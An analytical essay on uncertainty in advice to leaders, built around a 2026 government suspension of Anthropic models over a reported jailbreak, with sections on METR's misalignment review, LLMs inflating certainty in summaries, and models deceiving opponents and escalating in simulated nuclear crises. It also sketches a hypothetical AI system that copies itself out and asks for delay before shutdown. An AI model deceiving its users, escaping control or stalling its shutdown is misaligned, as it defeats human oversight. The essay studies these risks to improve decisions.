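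On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

### Two versions of Friday afternoon

Officials and people close to Anthropic gave reporters conflicting accounts. The table draws on Cai and Haslett and on two reports from the news site Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and *They screwed us* (2026).

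| Question | Officials' version | Company's version |
|---|---|---|
| Had the government accepted the release? | Anthropic failed to honor a recent executive order on advanced AI | The government knew of the release and did not object, or even approved it explicitly |
| How did officials ask for the withdrawal? | They begged Anthropic for hours to work with them | They set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat |
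| How did Anthropic respond? | It dismissed the problem as isolated and would not act | It did not refuse to resolve the problem |
| How serious was the bypass? | It was a threat to national security | It was narrow and fairly simple, and other models could do the same things |

The accounts of a 90-minute deadline and of hours of argument could both be true. A person close to Anthropic told Cai and Haslett that officials first asked for Amodei around noon and reached him within an hour and 15 minutes. That left about four hours before the letter arrived, enough time for both. Even in the White House official's account, Amodei asked for more time and information, while Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

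The disagreement about the release is harder to resolve. Anthropic's side made two different claims, that "the government did not object" and that "the government gave explicit approval." Officials might have stayed silent because they had tested Fable and thought the risk was low, or because they had found no reason to object in the time they had. If the government's testers had written down a probability that someone would defeat the safeguards within a month, both sides could have checked on Friday whether Amazon's finding justified changing it.

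### Proof of what?

A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had run Amazon's findings past the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, and felt it had "proof". That night, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the affair "a misunderstanding". Each word suggests that the speaker had little doubt, but the decision depended on three separate claims:

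- Amazon's technique got past some of Fable's safeguards
- it gave attackers abilities they could not get from other tools
- someone would use those abilities to do serious damage before Anthropic could fix the problem

Anthropic accepted the first claim, at least for a narrow bypass, but denied the second. The third matters little unless the second is true. An official with proof of the first could easily have felt sure of all three. None of the published accounts gives a probability for any of them.

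The wording of the original warning did not make clear how dangerous the information was. According to *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, Jassy said that his researchers had used Fable to obtain "information that could be used in cyberattacks". That phrase would be equally true of an ordinary computer security textbook and a plan for shutting down a power grid. Sherman Kent wanted advisers to reserve "could" for things whose likelihood they cannot judge.

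Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the most advanced models, including those from other companies, according to Herrera and Nolan. This part of the warning had no visible effect on the order, which covered only Anthropic's models. An administration official told Axios that other models fell short of the level Mythos had set. That may have been a considered judgment, but it's also possible that the warning narrowed from a whole industry to one product as people passed it on.

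Officials had heard Amodei compare the dangers of Anthropic's technology to a nuclear bomb, so his refusal to withdraw a model with a known weakness baffled them. The two positions were compatible, because he had warned that misuse of such a model could do enormous harm, and on Friday he said that this particular bypass was very unlikely to cause it.

Officials could have accepted both statements and still had reason to act. Suppose serious misuse would do 1,000 times as much harm as withdrawing the models for a few weeks. Withdrawal would then be justified if the probability of serious misuse were above 0.1 percent, and a leader cannot tell from the word "minor" whether it is. The threshold would be higher if withdrawal did more harm. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that allied countries lost a tool for defending their networks,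 so the order did some harm to security as well as to business.

### What other testers had already found

Officials also had to judge whether a much broader bypass was likely to follow. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested Fable, and on release day its head of adversarial testing wrote publicly that his team had made "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak, one that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. Three days later Anthropic wrote that no tester had found one yet, but that someone probably would eventually. These statements can all be true, but "substantial progress" sounds alarming and "not yet" sounds reassuring, and neither phrase gives the chance that attackers would have a universal jailbreak within, say, a month.

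Amazon's finding may have been weak evidence that a universal jailbreak was near. Anthropic had said at the release that every company's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so testers could expect to find one whether or not a universal jailbreak was within reach. If an adviser had started with a 10 percent chance of a universal jailbreak within a month, Amazon's finding should have left the figure close to 10 percent. If the British team's progress was three times as likely when a universal jailbreak was near as when it was not, it should have raised the figure to 25 percent. An adviser could have used numbers like these, which are invented, to explain to Bessent why a public British post might matter more than a private call from a chief executive.

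A better warning on Friday morning might have been: "We're sure the bypass works. We think there's about a 10 percent chance that it gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere. We have low confidence in that estimate because we've had the report for less than a day, but we could test other models over the weekend and know much more by Monday." Officials would then have had to ask how much damage attackers could do in three days. If they expected very little, they would have had good reason to wait.

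They might also have looked for a less disruptive precaution. Anthropic can make its safeguards stricter, though this also blocks more harmless requests, and it later did so for the behavior in Amazon's report. Tightening them temporarily might have reduced the risk without withdrawing the model, much as switching off the riskiest functions did in the invented case of the AI service. Neither Anthropic nor Cai and Haslett mention anyone proposing this on Friday, and it might not have been technically possible in a few hours.

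### What each side had at stake

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sold access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. A withdrawal would hurt Amazon as both an investor and a seller, which makes the warning more credible. CIA director William Casey gave more weight to costly Soviet preparations than to bluster for the same reason. But Amazon also risked blame if attackers misused a model it supplied, and it had government customers to keep. Its spokesperson said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

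At least five other companies called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, sources told Axios. Six warnings were much stronger evidence than one if each company had run its own tests. If the others had only heard about Amazon's report, their calls made the warning sound stronger but added almost no evidence. The published accounts do not make clear which was the case.

Anthropic had even more reason to call the problem small, because investors had recently valued it at $965 billion and it had filed to sell shares to the public. The officials had not stopped Fable's release, so blaming the company's assurances was easier for them than admitting that they had missed something. The administration had also been in a long dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, denied that the dispute had anything to do with the order.

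Several officials complained about Anthropic's attitude more than about the bypass. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company was "overly confident" and had shown a "lack of seriousness". A leader who cannot check a technical claim may reasonably consider how the expert behaves. But manner is poor evidence, because experts may sound dismissive both when they are right that a danger is small and when they are hiding a large one.

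### Later evidence on the severity

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on the day the controls ended, Anthropic reported that less capable models, including some from other companies, could find the same software flaws that Fable had found in Amazon's tests. In one case Fable had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same. If this is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing new, and the second of the three claims was false.

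Most of that evidence comes from Anthropic. Anthropic gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. After reading it, she told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. Anthropic also wrote that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's summary of the researchers' view rather than a finding they published.

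The government never publicly accepted that the bypass had been harmless. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he cited an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). That wording fits the officials' view that the danger had been real and that Anthropic then reduced it. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), his letter of 30 June based the decision on Anthropic's promises to report security risks and coordinate future releases, and reserved the right to bring the controls back.

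The available evidence therefore supports Anthropic's view of how much the bypass helped attackers. It doesn't settle whether officials were wrong to act, since they had to decide based on what they knew that Friday. Their strongest defense is that they could not simply take the company's word. The strongest point against them is that Anthropic had already told them other public models could do the same, and government testers could have checked that claim quickly.

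Anthropic's new safeguard stops the reported technique in more than 99 percent of attempts. The figure covers only that technique, but a hurried official could take it to mean that Fable is 99 percent safe. Anthropic did not give an estimate of the chance that someone will find another technique.

Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale that companies and governments can use to discuss jailbreaks. Anthropic's published draft has five levels, from 0 to 4, each several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on how much a technique adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily attackers could find it. A technique that adds nothing scores zero regardless of the other factors. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would probably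 have scored zero, but officials who believed that it unlocked dangerous abilities would have scored it higher. With the scale, the two sides would at least have seen exactly what they disagreed about. Officials would still have needed an estimate of how likely an attack was before the problem could be fixed.

### What a recent, partly anonymous account can support

The best-supported facts in this story come from documents and from points both sides accept. Bloomberg obtained a copy of Lutnick's letter. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the News Times article that carried Bloomberg's report, says he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Both sides agree that the administration asked Anthropic to take Fable down and that Anthropic did not do so before the order.

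The details of the calls are much less certain. Nearly everyone who described them did so anonymously and had a reason to make one side look better. The same few people may also have spoken to several outlets, so news reports that agree may not independently confirm each other. When officials and the company's allies agree on something that embarrasses one side, such as Amodei's refusal, that detail deserves more trust than either side's description of its own conduct.

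The bypass also may not have been the main reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing one person, that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. These accounts could help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which was never open to the public. If they are right, a better estimate of the danger from Amazon's bypass might not have changed the decision.

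The lack of any published probability is also weak evidence about what officials heard. Reporters wanted to know who had called whom and who had been angry, and might have left out a remark about odds. The NSA may have given Bessent a careful classified estimate. The public record supports only the narrower claim that neither the government, when it withdrew a product from hundreds of millions of people, nor the company, when it defended the product, publicly stated how likely the harm was.

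Agencies also had no formal point at which they had to compare their views. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). A review would have taken time that officials believed they did not have, but it would also have given other agencies a chance to question what the NSA's "proof" showed.

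### The government's own testers

A government with its own trusted testers would not have to choose between a company that made a model and another that had invested in it. CAISI was the obvious candidate because its researchers could have compared Fable with other models themselves. By November 2026 it seems to have become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. That month the Associated Press reported that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The report, published by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), describes the center as an independent division of the Commerce Department and says the arrangement raised concerns about its independence.

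One advantage of a direct line to the White House is that testers can correct a misunderstanding immediately, as Kent did when the State Department asked him about Yugoslavia. In June, by contrast, Amazon's researchers gave a technical finding to Jassy, who passed it to Bessent, who relayed it to a meeting he joined remotely.

Officials who have already made up their minds may make clear to the testers which answer they want. Informal reports make this pressure harder to detect, because there may be no dated record of what the testers thought before they heard from the White House. The Associated Press story does not establish that anyone has altered a finding. But a company that disputes the center's next warning now has reason to question whether the estimate came from the testers alone, which will make an argument like the one in June harder for the center to settle.

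### METR: low risk, on inadequate evidence

Outside evaluators are another source of advice. On 20 October 2026 the evaluation group METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (its models pursuing aims that their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. But METR found that Anthropic's report fell far short of what would be needed to rule out misalignment with confidence, and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

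METR had stated a probability and a confidence separately, which a hurried reader might mistake for a contradiction. It thought the risk was low but considered the evidence for that judgment weak, much as the CIA had been almost certain about the reactor at al-Kibar while having low confidence. A leader given only METR's best guess might have stopped worrying, while one given only its criticism of the report might have concluded that catastrophe was likely.

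The weakness of the methods matters because a test that often misses problems offers little reassurance when it finds none. Similarly, the lack of an open mobilization in 1983 was weak evidence that Soviet leaders were calm if frightened leaders might have prepared quietly.

METR also explained that it thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. A leader can use this reason to judge how long the estimate is likely to hold. Good safeguards might still protect people from a more capable model, but limited ability stops protecting them once a company builds a model without those limits.

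A leader would also need a number, because a "low" chance of catastrophe could mean 1 in 1,000 to one reader and 1 in 30 to another. METR had seen examples that the public has not, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official who knew only that evidence would have been more reassured than METR was.

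## How an AI emergency could suffer from these failures or exploit them

The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 is the closest thing yet to a national AI emergency, but officials were responding to a possible danger rather than damage already under way. Any account of how advice would fail in a worse case therefore combines evidence from real decisions and experiments, predictions that assume people will behave the same way again, and conjecture.

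### When nobody is trying to mislead the leader

Advisers often start from the share of similar alarms that proved real, but they may have only a handful of past alarms to compare with a suspected loss of control over an AI system. Suppose there have been three, all false. That would happen 94 percent of the time if 2 percent of such alarms were real, and about a third of the time if 30 percent were. Such a short record can't rule out either rate, so advisers would rely heavily on intuition. Friedman's surveys have shown how overconfident officials' intuition can be, and similar overconfidence about an unfamiliar AI system is likely.

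Experts would probably disagree too, as they already do about AI's largest risks. A leader who heard 5 percent from one expert and 60 percent from another might call the odds fifty-fifty, as Obama did before the Abbottabad raid. Most of the facts that could settle the disagreement would be in the AI company's records. In June 2026 officials had to rely on companies with a stake in the answer. They will likely have to again, because the engineers who run a system can usually search it faster than an outside agency.

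An AI incident could also change faster than agencies can agree on an estimate. In 1962 nobody revised the Cuban estimate during the weeks when the convoy reports were arriving. If the number of compromised computers doubled every hour and agencies took six hours to agree on an estimate, the incident would be 64 times as large as the estimate described by the time the leader received it. That speed is conjecture, but even with a much slower spread, an estimate that took three weeks would be out of date.

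Repeated false alarms could make a leader stop paying attention to warnings, even if the advisers were perfectly calibrated. If each warning has a 6 percent chance of being real, the first ten will all be false about 54 percent of the time. Kent expected leaders to tire of worst-case estimates, and they would probably also tire of ten careful warnings. Advisers might then start leaving out small chances, as the agencies did in their key judgments on Soviet fears in 1984.

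### What language models mean by "likely"

Officials with hundreds of reports and a few hours to read them will probably ask language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to summarize them. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), such models are already entering defense and national security work. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a model can still affect the assessments and options those humans receive.

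Language models don't use probability words quite as people do. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared several models with 123 people on 17 words and phrases. The study appeared in a journal in 2026, and a co-author described it in Fortune (2026). GPT-4 agreed with people on "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even", but differed significantly on 12 of the 17. USC Viterbi's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026) gives the example that chatbots use "likely" to mean 80 percent, while people take it to mean 65. GPT-4's typical figure for "we doubt" also moved by 40 points when it was prompted in Chinese instead of English. An error that large could matter if two governments used a model to translate each other's messages, though this is conjecture, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

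Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 AI models ten times each what percentage matched each of 11 probability terms. They compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the terms in the same order as people and gave matching figures for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but their figures were higher for most of the others. The widest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 percent among models and 37 among people. When a model's output describes a danger as "unlikely", a human reader will therefore probably infer a somewhat smaller chance than the percentage the model gives for that word. Wark found a similar gap in 1964 between analysts and the policy officers who read their reports.

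The same researchers gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number that word meant. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was 4.5 points from the original number, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 6.6 points away. Four small models missed by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time. An agency that ran a small model on its own secure computers could have this problem without noticing.

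Models have more trouble expressing how firm an estimate is than how likely an event is. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models on lists of 100 estimates of the chance of an event, such as a flood. The estimates clustered tightly in some lists and were more spread out in others. For each list, a model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how uncertain the prediction was. Scores ran from 0 to 1 and were higher when stronger phrases went with higher figures and when a model used the whole scale. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for uncertainty.

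The models kept using middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" however widely the estimates varied. Giving them the central figure and how concentrated the estimates were did not help. Most of the nine models were small, and some of the low scores may reflect sensible caution about extreme phrases. GPT-5.4's uncertainty score also rose to 0.57 when the researchers measured the spread differently. Even so, a leader who relied on such a summary might learn the odds but not whether they were well supported or a rough guess.

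### A 30 percent judgment on its way to the president

A summary can also drop the doubt. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, asked three models to summarize 1,200 hospital documents for other clinicians. When a summary included a medical finding, it kept the original degree of certainty less than half the time. About two in five of these findings became flat statements, so "possible pneumonia" could become "pneumonia". Only about 2 percent became more doubtful. When the researchers told the models to preserve doubt, the best result rose to about 63 percent of findings keeping their original certainty. These figures are rough because a computer program labeled the documents, and a check found it was right about 82 percent of the time.

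*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias when models rewrote single sentences. In plain paraphrases of scientific findings, five models changed the level of certainty 38 to 64 percent of the time. Most of the models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Repeated paraphrasing made the bias worse in medical text. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20 percent of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five. Larger models were not consistently better. Instructing models to preserve certainty made increases and decreases about equally common, but the level of certainty still changed in around 40 percent of the rewritten scientific sentences.

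People exaggerate too, and Belem and colleagues cite research suggesting that they inflate about 30 percent of scientific findings when passing them through the media. But when Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared model summaries directly with human ones in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, the odds of an overly broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

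Suppose an analyst writes: "There is about a 30 percent chance that the AI system has copied itself to computers outside the company. We have only one log file, and we expect better evidence by noon." A model condenses this and other reports into one page for a cabinet secretary. An aide then uses a model to turn that page into talking points for the president. By then, the estimate could have become a flat statement that the system has copied itself, or that it has not.

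| Stage | If the danger shrinks | If the danger grows |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's report | About a 30 percent chance that the system has copied itself | About a 30 percent chance that the system has copied itself |
| One-page summary | It is unlikely that the system has copied itself | The system may have copied itself |
| Talking points | There is no sign that the system has copied itself | The system has copied itself |

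"Unlikely" is a correct label for 30 percent on the American, British and IPCC scales, and in the table used to train models in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025). But people typically read it as about 16 percent. Suppose that disconnecting a group of data centers would do 25 units of harm and would prevent 100 if the system had escaped. The president should disconnect them if the chance of escape is 30 percent, but not if it is 16. If the danger is instead overstated, the president might order a much more drastic shutdown that makes sense only above 60 percent. In both cases, the president no longer hears that the evidence is a single log file and that better evidence is due by noon.

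Experiments on medical and scientific text have shown models dropping hedges, as in the right-hand column. Models would likely do the same to some intelligence reports. The experiments give less evidence about how often a model would round "unlikely" down to nothing, so that step is conjecture.

When models rewrote complete radiology reports, they raised the certainty of only about 1 to 3 percent of the sentences. If errors were unrelated, a briefing with ten uncertain judgments would have about a 26 percent chance of containing at least one inflated judgment at the 3 percent rate, and an 89 percent chance at the 20 percent rate for single sentences. The hedges in these studies were mostly words. Models might preserve numerical probabilities better, and an aide can check in seconds whether "30 percent" is still on the page.

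### Forged evidence and manufactured doubt

A hostile state might want to provoke a damaging shutdown, while a company might want to prevent one. An AI system with aims of its own might want more time before anyone stopped it. Their motives and methods in a future emergency are conjecture, but some of these methods would have predictable effects on an estimate.

The possibility of forgery could do harm even when the evidence is real, because advisers would have to give that evidence less weight. Suppose advisers put the chance that an AI system has escaped at 7 percent and then receive a leaked log. Genuine logs like it turn up 50 percent of the time after an escape and 10 percent of the time otherwise. If forgery could be ruled out, the log should raise the estimate to about 27 percent. If there is also a 30 percent chance that a hostile state has planted such a log, whether or not the system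 has escaped, the estimate should rise only to about 12 percent. AI tools make convincing documents, voices and video cheaper to produce, so advisers in an AI emergency would probably have to allow for forgery.

Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI systems could overwhelm decision-makers with information in a crisis. Someone could also use AI to do this deliberately. Suppose advisers think there is a 2 percent chance that an AI system has escaped, then receive three reports, each twice as likely if it has escaped as if it hasn't. If the reports are independent, the chance rises to about 14 percent. If one sender had a language model write the same claim in three styles, the chance should rise only to about 4 percent. With the costs from the AI service example, officials should shut the system down immediately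 at 14 percent but wait a day at 4 percent. Officials faced a version of this problem in June 2026 when several companies called with warnings, though no forgery was involved.

A company that wanted to delay a shutdown could truthfully stress how much was still unknown and ask for one more day. An AI system could do the same. The request would probably appeal to officials like those in Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiment, who leaned toward more investigation even when it was expected to reveal little. The leader can ask what the extra day would reveal and how much damage could occur in the meantime.

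Someone who wanted quick action might offer false precision, such as "an 87.4 percent chance of attack within six hours". Friedman and colleagues found no sign that numbers made officials more willing to act, but their numbers were round and came with a warning that the judgments were subjective. A figure as precise as 87.4 percent might hurry a leader, but that is conjecture.

There is better evidence that people respond to how an AI system sounds. Belem and colleagues cite studies in which models changed people's beliefs more when their answers sounded more confident. Petridis and colleagues describe research by Steyvers and others in which longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, regardless of how accurate the answers were. Leaders in a crisis may be warier than the people in such studies, or may have less time to question what they read. An adviser can reduce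 the risk by cutting a long AI-written argument down to its evidence before a leader sees it.

### Models in simulated nuclear crises

Games offer some evidence of how AI models behave in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The models tried to deceive their opponents by signaling intentions they did not mean to follow.

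The models also escalated readily. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports that one or both sides used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and that strategic nuclear threats occurred in 76 percent. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that the models never used any of the eight options for backing down, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. They did sometimes reduce the level of violence.

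Deadlines changed the results sharply. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75 percent of those with one, while Claude Sonnet 4's win rate fell from 100 percent to 33 percent. Payne describes one model as passive in open-ended games but says it would use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. An agency that tested a model only on questions without time pressure might misjudge the advice the model would give in an emergency.

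The high rate of nuclear use may be due in large part to the games' design. Payne included random accidents that replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one, without telling the opponent. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, argues that these accidents caused more of the strategic nuclear wars than the models' own choices did. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a different game in which AI players representing two nuclear powers carried out nuclear demonstrations but at first avoided war. League and Dawson were surprised by this restraint, so they raised the stakes.

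The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues comes closer to testing an adviser's job, because each model recommends one course of action to a named country. Eight models answered questions based on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons 8 to 23 percent of the time, depending on the model. The benchmark has no correct answers, so these rates can't show which advice was bad.

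Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, shuffling the options each time. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. An official who asked once would see one recommendation and not know that asking again might produce a different one. The State Department's readers had a similar problem with "serious possibility" in 1951, but an official using a model can at least repeat the question and report how much the answers vary.

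Small changes to a question also affected the models' advice. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. Three chose them more often when the researchers added that the state's survival was in danger and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. Someone who wanted drastic advice might therefore get it through how they described the situation. A leader who receives a model's recommendation should be able to see the exact question that produced it.

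Payne's games show that models can plan a deception when the rules offer it as a move, but it is still conjecture that a model would deceive a government it was advising. Models may also behave differently in tests than in real use.

### Could AI improve the advice?

AI systems could also correct some of advisers' failures. Alexander described their strong record on traditional forecasting questions, which is a good reason to consult them. They can produce a new estimate whenever a report arrives. A forecasting system can also answer thousands of questions whose outcomes later become known, so a government could measure its calibration far better than a cabinet adviser's.

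The best models already use words for likelihood more consistently than people do. In the study by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, GPT-5.4 chose the same phrase whenever it was given the same estimates. On average, its choices were within about 8 percentage points of the middle of the range experts assign to each phrase.

Training may also help models express their doubts. Eikema and colleagues asked models the same questions repeatedly and measured how well the certainty of each model's wording matched the consistency of its answers. On their scale, 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Three fairly small models scored about 0.5 before training and between 0.71 and 0.79 after the more successful of two methods. Accuracy fell only slightly in the model they checked. The questions were trivia, so we can only guess whether the gain would carry over to intelligence reports.

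An AI system's good forecasting record may not carry over to an AI emergency, because it's still unclear how well these systems answer conditional questions, such as what would happen with and without a shutdown. If new evidence is forged, fast updating can also spread the mistake sooner. If several agencies use the same model, their estimates may share its errors, and their agreement would then add little evidence.

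Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) argues that AI should augment, not replace, human judgment in national security. This will be hard to ensure if a leader has ten minutes and reads only a page that a model wrote. One safeguard is to give the model's estimate separately from the advisers' and explain any large gap. If the advisers say 5 percent and the model says 25 percent, the model may have counted past incidents that the advisers forgot, or it may have treated one forged report as ten. The leader needs to know which before deciding how much weight to give the model's estimate.
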